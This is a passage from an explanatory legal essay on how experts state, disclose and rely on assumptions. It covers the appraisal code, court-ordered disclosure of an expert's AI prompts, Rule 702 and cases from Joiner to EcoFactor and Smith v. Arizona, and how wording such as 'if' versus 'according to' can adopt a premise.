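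The appraiser must state every extraordinary assumption and hypothetical condition clearly and conspicuously in the report, and must add that using them might have affected the results. The separate labels let a reader tell whether the appraiser thinks the assumption could be true. An ordinary conditional answer, such as "If the site is uncontaminated, it is worth $2 million," doesn't show whether the appraiser has no idea about contamination or knows the site is contaminated.

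The code also avoids long lists of trivial assumptions. An appraiser who has seen no sign of termites may assume a house has none. This is a general assumption and doesn't need the special disclosure. If the appraiser notices something suspicious but still assumes there are no termites, that becomes an extraordinary assumption and must be reported as one. The duty therefore depends on what the appraiser finds, which is a weakness because an appraiser who looks less carefully finds less to report.

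### Prompts as part of the basis

Experts now make some of their assumptions while instructing an AI. In 2021 the Conservation Law Foundation (CLF), an environmental group, sued Shell and related companies, alleging that they had failed to prepare a petroleum terminal in New Haven, Connecticut, for floods and severe storms. CLF hired Naomi Oreskes, a Harvard historian of science, to report on what the companies knew. They had too many documents to read, so her research assistant, Alexander Kaurov, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to pick out relevant ones, which she then read. At her deposition she said she had used "AI as a sieve".

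Shell's lawyers asked for any AI prompts that Oreskes or her team had used in producing the report, and on 18 May 2026 Magistrate Judge Thomas Farrish ordered CLF to disclose them. "An expert witness's methodology is fair ground for discovery," he wrote (quoted in Volokh, *AI Prompts Used by Expert Are Subject to Compelled Discovery*, 2026), and the way Oreskes narrowed down the documents was part of her methodology. Mayer Brown's *Court Orders Disclosure of Expert Witness's AI Prompts* (2026) describes this as apparently the first federal decision of its kind.

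CLF argued that an agreement between the parties protected the prompts because it covered an expert's "notes". Farrish replied that such an agreement "must be quite clear" and that this one was not, according to Arnold & Porter's *Court Rules Expert's AI Prompts Are Fair Game Under Rule 26* (2026). CLF also said that Oreskes had used only "search terms", which it had already handed over, but the word "prompt" appeared in Kaurov's own declaration.

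The difference matters for finding assumptions. *When Your Expert Uses AI* (2026), an account by Minerva26, a company that sells legal research tools, points out that a keyword is only one part of an instruction to a language model. The rest tells the model what to do with the keyword, and the model judges relevance by meaning. Someone who tells the model to return documents that discuss sea-level rise assumes that the important ones discuss it in a form the model will recognise. The model might not return an engineer's request for a higher wall around a storage tank. Oreskes would then never have seen the request, and nothing in her report would show that it was missing.

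CLF told the court that the prompts had only helped to "cull a large document universe" and that Oreskes never considered them in forming her opinions, as Clark (2026) reports in *Climate lawsuit hints at how courts may treat AI*. This objection has some force, since lawyers do not usually demand every search an expert has typed into Google, and Mayer Brown called the precedent for the order thin. But the prompts may have shaped her conclusions even if she never looked at them, because she could not form an opinion on any document they excluded.

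The district judge, Vernon Oliver, suspended the order in June while he reviewed it, and upheld it in full on 20 November, adding as a second reason that prompts used to decide which documents an expert reviews are part of "the basis" for her opinions under Rule 26, as Minerva26 explains in *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026). Under Oliver's reasoning, an expert must include these prompts in her report from the start, whereas Farrish's reasoning gave Shell the prompts because it had asked for them. Other courts do not have to follow Oliver, and The Initial Report's *When an Expert Team Used AI to Search Case Documents* (2026) notes that the May order did not decide questions about lawyers' own prompts or the admissibility of expert evidence.

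CLF has until 18 December to comply, and it may have little to hand over. Kaurov said in his declaration that he had used the prompts and the model's answers interactively and had not saved a complete log. If CLF finds nothing more after a diligent search, the May order requires it to say so in a signed response, and it risks sanctions if that proves untrue. Without a record of the expert's assumptions, the duty to disclose them would do little good, because Shell could not check what the sieve took out.

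When prompts survive, they can be very damaging. *Show How 3M Is 0% at Fault* (Koebler, 2026) describes an expert who used ChatGPT to write a report defending the manufacturer 3M in a lawsuit over an explosion that killed three people. According to *Show Your Work* (Bacina), the opposing lawyers noticed an exhibit that looked AI-generated, demanded the prompts and received 350 pages of conversations. The expert had asked for help to "show how 3M is 0% at fault for the explosion", and about 90% of the report reportedly followed ChatGPT's output. The jury awarded more than $61 million and found 3M 30% liable.

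The expert gave ChatGPT the conclusion as its starting assumption, and his report presented it as the result of an analysis. The other side found out because someone noticed a suspicious exhibit, and might not have if the exhibit had been formatted more carefully. England's rule on instructions might not have exposed the assumption either, because it covers the instructions an expert receives, and this expert wrote the prompts himself.

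The Federal Court of Australia's practice note on generative AI, in force since 16 April 2026, requires disclosure whenever someone has used such a tool to summarise or analyse information that a witness relies on for an opinion. Bacina adds that the expert's report must still contain the expert's own opinion and reasoning. He describes a duty to disclose that the expert used AI, and thinks an opponent could probably get the prompts through ordinary discovery or a subpoena.

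## Which assumptions an expert may not accept

Courts let an expert assume a fact, even a disputed one, only if some evidence supports it. Disclosing the assumption does not remove this requirement. Courts also give no effect to an opinion that depends on something the undisputed evidence contradicts.

In the van case, a bystander says the pedestrian was 130 feet away when he stepped out, and the pedestrian says it was 200. The engineer may assume either distance. She may not assume there was oil on the road if no witness saw any and no photograph shows it. If both sides accept the van's data recording, which shows 30 miles an hour, an opinion that assumes 50 is worthless no matter how good her calculation is.

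### Some evidence, but not proof

The Judicial Council of California lists the state's main authorities on expert assumptions under its instruction on hypothetical questions. Under *Hyatt v. Sierra Boat Co.* (1978), a hypothetical question must rest on "facts shown by the evidence", and appeal courts rely heavily on the trial judge's view of whether the evidence is sufficient. *Vang* rules out opinions based on conjecture or on "assumptions of fact without evidentiary support". *People v. Sanchez* (2016) sounds stricter, since it allows an opinion on a hypothetical whose case-specific facts are "properly proven".

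In practice, this means the lawyer needs evidence from which a jury could find the fact. No one can be required to establish the fact before the expert assumes it, because the jury has not decided anything yet. For the 130 feet, one bystander's testimony will probably be enough, even if two others disagree.

The rule makes sense because an opinion about an oily road cannot properly help jurors who have no evidence of oil. They could use it only by treating the lawyer's question as evidence. The clinic manager's 40% would have some support if it came from a consultant's forecast or the records of one busy spring, and none if she made it up, but the AI receives the same request either way.

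### What Rule 702 requires

In American federal courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs whether an expert may testify at all. Under the version in force since 1 December 2023, the side offering the expert must show the judge that it is more likely than not that:

- the expert's specialised knowledge will help the fact-finder understand the evidence or decide a fact in issue;
- the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data;
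- the testimony is the product of reliable principles and methods;
- the opinion stays within what those methods, reliably applied to the facts at hand, can support.

Cruz (2023), in *Federal Rule of Evidence 702*, writes that this burden had always rested on the side offering the expert. But the old rule did not state the standard of proof, so lawyers had to find it in case law. The Supreme Court had mentioned it only in a footnote to *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the decision that made trial judges responsible for screening expert evidence. According to the Federalist Society's *A Brief Guide to the 2023 Amendments to the Federal Rules*, the change was meant to fix courts' widespread misapplication of the rule. Many judges had left it to the jury to weigh whether an expert's opinion had a sufficient basis.

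The amendment also reworded the last requirement, which used to be that the expert had applied the methods reliably. Now the opinion itself must reflect a reliable application of them. If the engineer's method gives a stopping distance of 150 to 200 feet, she should not tell the jury that the van certainly needed 175.

The judge must find it more likely than not that the engineer has a sufficient basis for her opinion, but need not find that the pedestrian was probably 130 feet away. A judge who thinks 200 feet is the better estimate should still let her testify about 130 if the bystander's evidence is enough to support it. The rule-makers wrote in 2000 that the requirement of sufficient facts does not let a judge exclude an expert because the judge "believes one version of the facts and not the other". They added in a 2023 note that when experts disagree because they rely on contested facts,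 the jury can settle the facts and so decide which expert to believe.

### The gap between the data and the opinion

An expert can have real data that doesn't support their conclusion. Robert Joiner, an electrician for the city of Thomasville, Georgia, often had to put his hands and arms into the fluid that cooled the city's transformers. In 1983 the city found PCBs, hazardous chemicals that Congress had largely banned five years earlier, in some of the fluid. Joiner developed lung cancer in 1991 and sued the manufacturers. He had smoked for about eight years, but his experts said that PCBs and two groups of related chemicals, furans and dioxins, had probably contributed to the cancer.

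The trial judge found a genuine dispute about whether Joiner had been exposed to PCBs, so his experts could assume that he had. The judge found no genuine dispute about furans and dioxins, and ruled that he had not shown exposure to them. (An appeals court reversed that ruling, and the Supreme Court left the question open.)

That left the link between PCBs and the cancer, which the U.S. Supreme Court's *General Electric Co. v. Joiner* (1997) examined study by study. The experts had relied on infant mice that developed tumours after researchers injected massive doses of PCBs into their stomachs or abdomens. Joiner was an adult with a much smaller exposure and a different kind of cancer. There were also four studies of people:

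- The researchers who studied workers at an Italian capacitor plant declined to link their lung cancer deaths to exposure there.
- Deaths at a PCB factory in Illinois were somewhat higher than expected, but the difference was not statistically significant.
- A Norwegian study concerned mineral oil and did not mention PCBs.
- A group in Japan had been exposed to PCBs but had also eaten toxic rice oil.

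The Court held that a judge need not admit an opinion connected to the data "only by the *ipse dixit* of the expert", meaning only by the expert's word. The judge may conclude that there is "too great an analytical gap" between the data and the opinion.

The mouse studies were real, but the experts also assumed, without support, that results in infant mice carry over to an adult electrician. Joiner's lawyers did not defend that assumption. They argued as if the only issue were whether animal studies can ever support an expert's opinion. A consultant who predicted 40% growth at the clinic from figures for a children's hospital abroad would similarly have to explain why those figures apply to the clinic.

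*Joiner* allowed the trial judge to exclude the experts but did not establish that every judge would have had to, because the Court asked only whether the judge had abused a trial judge's discretion over evidence. But the Court also weakened a statement in *Daubert* that judges should look only at an expert's methods, not the conclusions. According to Faegre Drinker's *Eleventh Circuit Affirms Exclusion of Expert Opinion Based on Unjustified Analogy* (2022), the rule-makers later built *Joiner*'s approach into the text of Rule 702.

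### When undisputed facts contradict the expert

A court can also reject an expert's opinion after the jury has accepted it. In 1980 Liggett, a small cigarette company, began selling generic cigarettes for about 30% less than branded ones. Its larger rival Brown & Williamson brought out its own generics in 1984 and undercut Liggett for 18 months. Liggett sued, claiming that Brown & Williamson was selling below cost to slow the growth of cheap cigarettes and would recover its losses later through higher prices. Liggett's economist testified that the plan had a reasonable prospect of working. After a 115-day trial, the jury agreed and found damages of $49.6 million.

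In *Brooke Group Ltd. v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp* (1993), the Supreme Court held that the evidence could not support the verdict. It was undisputed that Brown & Williamson had offered its generics to a thousand wholesalers who had never bought any, and had spent some $10 million on discount stickers for the cartons. Both steps expanded the part of the market that the company was supposedly trying to shrink. The Court wrote that an expert's opinion cannot support a verdict when "indisputable record facts contradict or otherwise render the opinion unreasonable".

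Three justices dissented. Justice Stevens pointed out that Brown & Williamson had lost almost $15 million on its generics, and he took this as powerful evidence that its executives expected to raise prices later. The gap between generic and branded prices did narrow, from roughly 40% in 1985 to 27% in 1989. The justices disagreed about whether the undisputed facts, such as the existence of the stickers, left any room for the economist's conclusion. That question is much harder to settle than a reading on a data recorder.

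### The thermostat licences in *EcoFactor v. Google*

The same disagreement divided the Federal Circuit, the appeals court that hears American patent cases, in *EcoFactor, Inc. v. Google LLC* (2025). EcoFactor sued Google in January 2020, claiming that Google's Nest thermostats infringed its patent on the operation of smart thermostats. A patent owner who wins can recover a reasonable royalty, which experts often estimate by asking what the two companies would have negotiated just before the infringement began.

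EcoFactor's damages expert, David Kennedy, looked at licences that EcoFactor had granted to Daikin, Schneider and Johnson Controls. He told the jury that the three companies had agreed to a certain rate per unit and that "Google should pay the same rate". The rate is confidential, and the published opinion calls it $X. The jury awarded $20,019,300, an amount that neither side had proposed.

The three companies had each paid a lump sum to settle a lawsuit. The rate appears only in an opening "whereas" clause of each licence, where EcoFactor represents that it accepted the lump sum based on what EcoFactor believes is a reasonable royalty. Schneider's clause adds that it should not be read as Schneider's agreement that the rate is reasonable. Under the payment terms of the Daikin and Schneider licences, the amount paid does not depend on sales and is not a royalty.

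Crouch (2025), a patent law commentator, calls these "performative" settlement agreements, crafted during litigation. EcoFactor had put its own number into the contracts, and its expert then told a jury that three other companies had accepted it. The clinic manager would do something similar if she had the board's minutes record that she expects 40% growth, then cited the minutes as proof that the board agreed.

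Kennedy also relied on EcoFactor's chief executive, Shayan Habib, who testified that each lump sum was $X multiplied by the company's past and projected sales. But neither Kennedy nor anyone at EcoFactor, including Habib, had seen the sales data. Without that data, Kennedy could not work out the rate from a lump sum. For example, a hypothetical payment of $1 million could be $1 each on a million thermostats or $4 each on 250,000.

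The Federal Circuit ruled 8–2 that the judge should have excluded Kennedy's testimony, and it ordered a new trial on damages. Chief Judge Moore wrote for the majority that Kennedy "did not merely assume, without himself endorsing" that the licences reflected the rate. He had presented this as his own expert opinion. The companies had either agreed to the rate or not, so this was not an estimate on which experts might reasonably differ. A judge fails as gatekeeper by letting an expert testify when the evidence is "contrary to a critical fact upon which the expert relied".

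Judge Reyna, in dissent, thought the majority had picked one side's version of the facts. In his view, Habib was entitled to testify to what he understood about the deals, and undisputed market shares gave a rough idea of each company's sales, which could be used to check the rate. The record also included emails in which Johnson asked whether the "rates" applied to all licensees and wrote that it was applying them. The majority refused to count the emails because Kennedy had not relied on them, and Rule 702 concerns the expert's own basis, not everything in the record. Reyna added that any error was harmless because the jury had heard about $X from Habib without objection and had apparently awarded much less than that rate would produce. The majority replied that it could not be sure Kennedy had not influenced the award.

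Judge Stark, the other dissenter, agreed that judges should exclude testimony "unquestionably at odds" with the evidence behind it. But he did not think this record was so one-sided, because Schneider might have agreed to use $X in the calculation while disputing that it was reasonable. Stark thought the holding was too narrow to matter much in other cases, but feared that trial judges would take it as a reason to limit damages experts to undisputed facts.

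The majority seems right about Daikin and Schneider. Stark's reading explains why Schneider might have refused to call the rate reasonable, but it is hard to reconcile with a payment term that says the amount is not based on sales at all. Johnson is a closer case because its licence has no such term. The licence did not contradict the premise that Johnson agreed to $X, even if it did not support it, and the emails gave the premise some support. Kennedy's own method caused a different problem for the Johnson licence, because he testified that the value of a settlement lies almost entirely in the patents asserted in the lawsuit, and the Johnson lawsuit had not involved the patent that Google infringed.

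Even when a premise depends on a contract, judges can be unsure whether an expert may accept it. A three-judge panel had upheld the award in June 2024 by two votes to one, according to the law firm Sterne Kessler's *EcoFactor, Inc. v. Google LLC*. Judge Lourie, one of the two, joined the majority that overturned it less than a year later. EcoFactor (2025) asked the Supreme Court to take the case, complaining that the Federal Circuit had decided it on a question of contract interpretation that neither side had briefed. The Court declined on 20 October 2025, as Robertson (2025) reports in *US Supreme Court turns away EcoFactor appeal over damages expert testimony*.

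### Leaving weak premises to the jury

The trial judge in *EcoFactor* had told Google "You can cross-examine" when it tried to exclude Kennedy. Many judges have taken the same view of weak premises. In *Kelly v. Martino* (1953), the court reasoned that an expert is responsible only for the conclusion drawn from the assumed facts. If the jury finds those facts unreliable, the opinion "falls of its own weight". Under *Daubert*, the proper ways to attack "shaky but admissible evidence" are cross-examination, contrary evidence and careful instruction on the burden of proof.

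This approach protects the jury's role and protects parties from a judge who is too confident about the facts. Joiner's case ended in the trial court without a jury hearing his experts. In *EcoFactor*, the low award may be a sign that cross-examination worked, although jurors who had never heard Kennedy might have awarded even less.

Cross-examination is a much better remedy for a disputed premise than for a contradicted one. If two bystanders disagree about where the pedestrian was, jurors can watch both testify and decide whom to believe, and a judge has no obvious advantage over them. If both sides accept the data recorder's reading of 30 miles an hour, jurors would be wrong to rely on an opinion that assumes 50, and hearing it makes that mistake more likely. But a judge must first decide whether a premise is disputed or contradicted, and the votes in *Brooke Group* and *EcoFactor* show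 that judges can disagree about that.

### Close enough in Australia

Australian courts openly tolerate some mismatch between the facts an expert assumes and the facts proved. The leading case is *Paric v John Holland (Constructions) Pty Ltd* (1985), decided by the country's highest court. As the Federal Court of Australia has summarised it, a doctor's opinion does not necessarily lose its value because the patient left something out of his medical history or materially misdescribed it. The effect on its value depends on how far the opinion relied on the error.

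Suppose a doctor is told that a man's back was healthy before he fell at work, and concludes that the fall caused his back pain. The doctor would probably still blame the fall after learning that the man had once taken two days off with a stiff back, but might not if he had had surgery on the same disc a year earlier. Mondaq's *Medical experts opinion valid even if facts or assumptions relied on* describes a ruling in which a defendant complained that the plaintiff's doctors had relied on inaccurate histories. The court accepted their opinions because the proved facts were "sufficiently like" the assumed ones, and because the doctors knew the full history by the time they testified.

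Justice Heydon, writing separately in the High Court of Australia's *Dasreef Pty Ltd v Hawchar* (2011), held that an expert's opinion is inadmissible unless there is, or will be, evidence capable of supporting facts similar enough to the assumed ones to give the opinion value. The Australian Law Reform Commission had denied in 1985 that any such rule existed, arguing that experts normally rely on technicians' reports and conversations with colleagues, and that proving all of these in court would be endless. Heydon thought an existing exception to the hearsay rule partly answered this objection because it lets experts draw on the literature and discussions behind their expertise. The other six judges did not need to decide the point, according to *The relevance of expert opinion* (2011), a post on a New Zealand criminal law blog.

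In practice, the Australian test may be close to the one *Vang* sets for California jurors. Under either approach, the size of the difference between the real and assumed facts is a poor guide to whether an opinion still holds. The engineer's opinion can still hold after an error of 30 feet, but the van needed 175 feet to stop, so if she assumed 174 feet and the true distance was 176, an error of two feet changes the answer. The test would not have helped Kennedy much, because a company's refusal to agree to a rate is not close to agreement.

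In *Dasreef*, Mr Hawchar had developed silicosis, a lung disease, after working for Dasreef amid silica dust. An expert gave a rough estimate of how much dust was in the air Hawchar breathed. The trial judge used it in a calculation that assumed 30 minutes of exposure a day, and got an average of 0.25 milligrams per cubic metre, just above the limit of 0.2. Assuming 24 minutes a day would have given exactly 0.2, which did not breach the limit. The High Court held that the expert's specialised knowledge did not support the estimate, so the judge had no evidence for the result. Hawchar still won, because his illness and the evidence of how Dasreef could have prevented it were enough without the calculation.

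## Whether repeating an assumption vouches for it

An expert who assumes a fact often has to mention it in court to explain her opinion. It isn't always clear whether she is telling the jury only that she assumed the fact, or also that it is true. The US Supreme Court divided over this question in two criminal cases where the prosecution's expert relied on laboratory tests that someone else had run.

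Both cases involved hearsay, which is a statement made outside the courtroom that a party uses to prove that what the speaker said is true. Suppose a bystander told a police officer that a van was speeding. If the officer repeats this at trial to prove the van's speed, it is hearsay, but it isn't if he repeats it to explain why he stopped the van, because that explanation holds even if the bystander was wrong.

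The Sixth Amendment gives a criminal defendant the right "to be confronted with the witnesses against him", so prosecutors can't use hearsay that is "testimonial" (roughly, a statement made to serve as evidence) unless the speaker is unavailable and the defendant has already had a chance to cross-examine them. In 2011 the Supreme Court applied this rule to a drunk-driving case in which the analyst who had tested the driver's blood was on unpaid leave. The state sent a colleague to court to present the analyst's certificate. The Court ruled that this was not enough because the colleague could not describe how the analyst had run the test or reveal whether misconduct was the reason for the leave.

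That decision did not cover an expert who gives her own opinion and repeats a colleague's findings only to explain what she based that opinion on. Lawyers call such findings basis evidence.

### The DNA profile in *Williams v. Illinois*

In February 2000 a man raped a young woman, L. J., in Chicago. The state police laboratory found semen on swabs taken from her at the hospital and sent them to Cellmark, a private laboratory in Maryland, which returned a man's DNA profile. Sandra Lambatos, a state forensic specialist, searched a database and matched the profile to Sandy Williams, whose blood the police had taken after an unrelated arrest. L. J. later picked him out of a lineup.

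Williams chose to be tried by a judge without a jury. Nobody from Cellmark testified. The prosecutor asked Lambatos whether a computer had matched Williams's profile to one "found in semen from the vaginal swabs" that the hospital had taken. She answered, "Yes, there was." Lambatos could compare two profiles, but she did not know first-hand where Cellmark's had come from. If someone there had mixed up two vials, she could have compared the profiles correctly and still been wrong about L. J.'s attacker.

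Alito, writing for four of the nine justices, called the source of the profile "a mere premise" of the prosecutor's question. In his view, Lambatos had assumed the source, much as an expert assumes the facts in a hypothetical question, and had testified only that two profiles matched, which was true wherever they came from. The prosecution still had to prove the source of Cellmark's profile, and Alito thought it had done so with shipping records and the match itself. There was no evidence that Cellmark had any other sample of Williams's DNA, so a mix-up was unlikely to have produced the profile of the man L. J. later identified.

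This is a strong argument that the premise was true, but it doesn't show that Lambatos merely assumed it. Justice Kagan, dissenting for four justices, pointed out that nothing in the testimony indicated that the premise was an assumption. Lambatos had agreed without qualification that the profile came from L. J.'s swabs. Kagan would have let her say that *if* Cellmark had properly tested the swabs, its report linked Williams to the assault.

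Kagan compared Lambatos to a police officer who hears from an eyewitness that an attacker had a star-shaped birthmark over his left eye. The officer arrests a man called Starr, who has one. At trial, the officer can't get around the Sixth Amendment by testifying that he *concluded* Starr was the attacker because a reliable eyewitness had described the birthmark. The description still helps the prosecution only if it is true, and Starr still can't question the eyewitness.

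Justice Thomas, writing only for himself, agreed with Kagan on this point. Illinois argued that the judge had heard Cellmark's findings only to help him evaluate Lambatos's opinion. Thomas saw no meaningful difference between hearing the findings for that purpose and hearing them for their truth, because nobody can evaluate the opinion without deciding whether the findings are true. Other evidence of where the profile came from might make the error harmless, but it would not change what the prosecution had used the findings for.

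Five justices had therefore rejected Alito's argument, and Kagan called his opinion a dissent "in all except its disposition". Williams still lost because Thomas voted with Alito and the three justices who joined him to uphold the conviction. Thomas thought the right to confront witnesses covered only formal statements, such as affidavits and depositions. He did not consider Cellmark's report formal enough because it was unsworn, and the two "reviewers" who signed it did not claim to have done the tests or certify anyone else's work.

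Alito accepted that a jury might have taken Lambatos's answer as proof of where the profile came from, but he thought no trial judge would make that mistake. The judge's remarks at the verdict raise some doubt about that. The judge called Lambatos "the best DNA witness I have ever heard" and said that Williams's DNA was in the semen "according to the evidence from the experts". Alito read this as crediting the experts only with the match. That is possible, but the judge may also have relied on Lambatos for where the profile came from, which she did not know.

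### Rast's notes in *Smith v. Arizona*

Because no single explanation had majority support, lower courts disagreed. Courts in Maine and Tennessee accepted that basis evidence is not admitted for its truth. Others rejected this, including California's in *People v. Sanchez* and the highest court in Massachusetts. According to the UNC School of Government's *U.S. Supreme Court Curtails Substitute Analyst Testimony* (2024), North Carolina and Arizona had generally let a substitute analyst testify. A majority of the U.S. Supreme Court settled the point in *Smith v. Arizona* (2024).

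In December 2019 police searched a property in Yuma County and found Jason Smith in a shed with a large quantity of what looked like drugs. Elizabeth Rast, an analyst at the state crime laboratory, tested eight items, typed up notes and signed a report. She later left the laboratory for unexplained reasons. Three weeks before the trial, the prosecutors replaced her with Greggory Longoni, an analyst from the same laboratory who had not been involved in the case. They told the court that he would give "an independent opinion" and that they expected him to reach the same conclusion.

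Longoni prepared by reading Rast's notes and report. When the prosecutor asked whether the laboratory's policies and practices "were followed" in testing Item 26, he said yes. He testified that the methods were a microscopic examination and a chemical colour test. When the prosecutor asked about a "blank", a check that the equipment is clean, he replied, "According to the notes, yes." He then gave his independent opinion that Item 26 was a usable quantity of marijuana.

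He had not seen Rast do any of this. If she had skipped the blank but recorded one anyway, he would have given the same answers.

The Arizona Court of Appeals upheld Smith's convictions, reasoning that Longoni had used Rast's work only to show the basis of his opinion. The Supreme Court rejected that argument. Kagan, now writing for the majority, held that when an expert supports an opinion by repeating an absent analyst's statements, and the statements "provide that support only if true", the prosecution has offered them for their truth. Longoni's opinion would have been worthless if Rast had lied about her tests.

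Kagan contrasted this with *Tennessee v. Street*, a 1985 case in which a murder defendant claimed that the sheriff had read him an accomplice's confession and forced him to repeat it. The prosecution presented the accomplice's confession to the jury to show how much it differed from the defendant's. The differences were evidence against his claim even if the accomplice's confession was entirely false.

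Seven justices joined this part of the opinion, and the other two agreed that Longoni had gone too far. The Court's view had changed since 2012 because its members had changed. TDCAA, an association of Texas prosecutors, notes that none of the five justices who sat in both cases had changed their mind.

The decision did not necessarily free Smith, because the U.S. Supreme Court left open whether Rast's notes were testimonial and sent the case back to Arizona. The Sixth Amendment would not keep out notes that analysts wrote mainly as reminders or to satisfy an accrediting body. It also usually won't matter when experts rely on books, journals and scientific studies, since researchers don't generally write them as evidence for a trial. The amendment protects only criminal defendants, but Kagan's reasoning about truth applies more widely, because a civil jury hearing an opinion based on someone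 else's test also has to decide whether to believe the test.

### What an expert may still say

Kagan gave examples of what Longoni could properly have told the jury. Because he worked in Rast's laboratory, he could describe from his own knowledge how it normally tested drugs and kept track of evidence. An expert from elsewhere could explain what a laboratory must do to be accredited. Either could answer a hypothetical question about what would follow if an out-of-court statement were true, but the prosecution would then have to prove the statement separately.

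Arizona would have found that difficult, because Rast was the obvious person to prove that she had run the tests, and the prosecutors had decided not to call her. According to Sharp (2026), in *Smith v. Arizona and the Problem of Teams*, prosecutors in this position are safest if the new analyst retests the evidence and testifies about the new results. That works for a bag of drugs if enough is left, but a pathologist can't always repeat an autopsy.

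Alito agreed that the case should go back to Arizona but called the majority's reasoning a "needless, unwarranted, and crippling wound on modern evidence law". He complained that prosecutors would have to return to using hypothetical questions, which the Federal Rules of Evidence had made unnecessary. His example came from the trial of Charles Guiteau, who shot President Garfield in 1881. Guiteau's lawyer asked a psychiatric witness to assume, among other things, that Guiteau had a "strong hereditary taint of insanity", honestly believed God had inspired the killing and had no other adequate motive. "Assuming those to be true," the witness answered, "I should say the prisoner was insane." Alito doubted jurors would remember that the facts in such a question were only hypothetical.

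Alito preferred the system under Rule 703 of the federal rules, which Arizona's rules closely follow. The rule lets an expert base an opinion on facts that would not themselves be admissible. The expert may repeat those facts to the jury only if their value in helping jurors evaluate the opinion substantially outweighs the risk of prejudice. If a party asks, the judge must also give a limiting instruction, telling jurors to use the facts to evaluate the opinion and not as proof that the facts are true. Courts generally presume that jurors obey such instructions, and Alito thought the majority must be assuming that they don't.

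If the jurors in Smith's case had received such an instruction and obeyed it, they could have used Rast's notes to check Longoni's reasoning and agreed that a substance with those test results is marijuana. But they would still have had no proof that Item 26 produced those results. Alito himself had written in *Williams* that an expert's testimony deserves no weight if the prosecution can't prove the essential facts behind it with other evidence. Arizona seems to have had very little such evidence apart from how the drugs looked and smelled. Longoni's opinion would have been nearly useless to the prosecution unless the jurors ignored the instruction.

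But Alito was right that basis evidence can be useful even if nobody decides whether it is true. A juror can judge whether a conclusion follows from Rast's notes without knowing whether the notes are accurate. Kagan wrote that jurors can't decide whether an opinion is credible without evaluating whether the facts behind it are true. Her point holds for the opinion that Item 26 is marijuana, but not for the opinion that it is marijuana *if the notes are accurate*.

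In practice, Alito's limits on what Longoni could say were close to the majority's. He would have let Longoni say that, based on the information in Rast's report and notes, the items contained drugs, but not that Rast had performed the tests, had done them correctly, or had tested the items seized from Smith. Sharp finds the majority's reasoning sound but thinks it largely failed to answer Alito's question of how a forensic report differs from the other material experts routinely rely on. Part of the answer is that a report may be testimonial and a journal article usually isn't, but that does not explain why an expert who cites a report vouches for it any more than one who cites an article.

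### Laboratories that work in teams

*Smith* involved one absent analyst, but many laboratories divide the work on a single sample among several people. Sharp cites an estimate of 14 to 30 people per case. If the final opinion depends on something each person recorded, the prosecution might have to call all of them. Courts in 2024 and 2025 disagreed about how broadly to apply *Smith*.

In *State v. Hale* (2024), an Ohio appeals court considered two analysts who had interpreted DNA results and written the reports without handling the samples or being in the laboratory where colleagues tested them. The court found that the analysts had relied on their absent colleagues' statements both by telling the jury what precautions the colleagues had taken and by basing their own conclusions on the colleagues' data. The defendant had a right to cross-examine the people who did the tests. The ruling goes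 further than telling analysts not to vouch for a colleague's procedures, because an analyst could say nothing about procedures and still rely on the data.

A Minnesota court was more lenient in *State v. Shea* (2024). It allowed testimony from a scientist who had reviewed a colleague's DNA test results, reasoning that she was "directly involved" in the case. Sharp doubts that this fits *Smith*, and the doubt seems justified. A reviewer can correct a faulty calculation she notices, but she can't tell from the results whether her colleague followed every step of the procedure.

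Other courts have asked whether an expert relied on a colleague's statements or only on "raw data". In *Gourley v. State* (2025), a Texas court allowed testimony from an analyst who had not run the drug test but had drawn his own conclusions from its data. The court held that the data were not testimonial. In *People v. Peterson* (2024), a Michigan court sent a case back to the trial judge because it couldn't tell what the parties meant by "raw" data.

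The term "raw data" can hide an assumption. Courts generally don't treat a machine's automatic output as a person's statement, and an expert who reads a printout may find no human claim in it. But somebody put a sample into the machine, and if it was the wrong sample, the printout is useless against the defendant. Sharp gives the example of a police officer who estimates a car's speed after a fatal crash and writes it in a notebook. Relying only on the notebook, a consultant later testifies that the car was going at that speed. Under *Smith* the notes are hearsay, but Sharp warns that a court could get around the decision by calling them raw data.

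### "If" and "according to"

In *Williams*, Kagan distinguished between "if X is true, then Y follows" and "Y is true because X is true (according to Z)". For Item 26, the first would be "If Rast ran these tests properly and got these results, it is marijuana." The second would be "According to her notes, Rast ran these tests properly and got these results, so it is marijuana." An opponent can challenge the first by questioning the expert about chemistry. The second also contains a claim about what happened in the laboratory, and only Rast can properly answer questions about that.

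"According to" identifies a source, but it doesn't make the conclusion conditional. Longoni used those words accurately about the blank, but he then gave an unconditional opinion that made sense only if he accepted what Rast had written.

The clinic's AI could do the same by writing, "According to management, demand will rise 40%, so the clinic needs 20 more nurses." The sentence attributes the forecast to management, but the AI adopts it by concluding that the clinic needs 20 more nurses. "The clinic needs 20 more nurses if demand rises 40%, as management expects" keeps the attribution without adopting the forecast. "Based on" can mean either "assuming" or "relying on", so a board member who reads "Based on 40% growth, we need 20 nurses" can't tell which the writer meant.

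Alito thought Kagan was giving too much weight to a few words. He said the prosecutor could have satisfied her by asking about the profile "produced by Cellmark" instead of the one found on L. J.'s swabs. Kagan replied that if prosecutors could so easily comply with the Constitution, "so much the better". Her argument was stronger, because Alito's revised question would have made it obvious that someone still had to connect Cellmark's profile to L. J.

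The majority's argument in *Smith* may also seem to rule out an openly marked assumption. The lawyer who asked the engineer to assume a distance of 130 feet wanted the jury to believe the pedestrian was 130 feet away, because her answer was useless to him unless they did. If a statement were offered for its truth whenever a party needed it to be true, the same objection would apply to every hypothetical question.

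The holding is narrower, since it concerns statements that support *the expert's opinion* only if they are true. The engineer's opinion is that the van could not have stopped *if* the pedestrian was 130 feet away. That opinion is just as sound if he was really 200 feet away. In the earlier arithmetic, the surveyors supplied the 0.9 and did not change the juror's 0.5. Longoni supplied the equivalent of the 0.9, but he also told the jurors that the laboratory's procedures had been followed, which invited them to raise their probability for the assumed facts to nearly 1. His only evidence that the procedures had been followed was what Rast had written.

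So the argument does not apply to a premise that an expert openly marks as assumed, as long as the conclusion is conditional too. But as in the clinic memo, the "if" covers only the assumption it names. Suppose Longoni had said, "If Rast's notes are accurate, the marijuana from Smith's shed was a usable quantity." He would have marked the accuracy of the notes as an assumption while stating outright that the substance was marijuana and that it came from Smith's shed.

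The disputed words in *Williams* were easy to miss for the same reason. The prosecutor described the profile as coming from L. J.'s swabs while asking Lambatos about something else, so a plain yes would also accept that description. Nobody asked her whether the profile came from those swabs. An AI could make the same mistake in a memo that calls the 40% increase a forecast on its first page and later refers to "the 20 nurses needed to meet next year's 40% increase".

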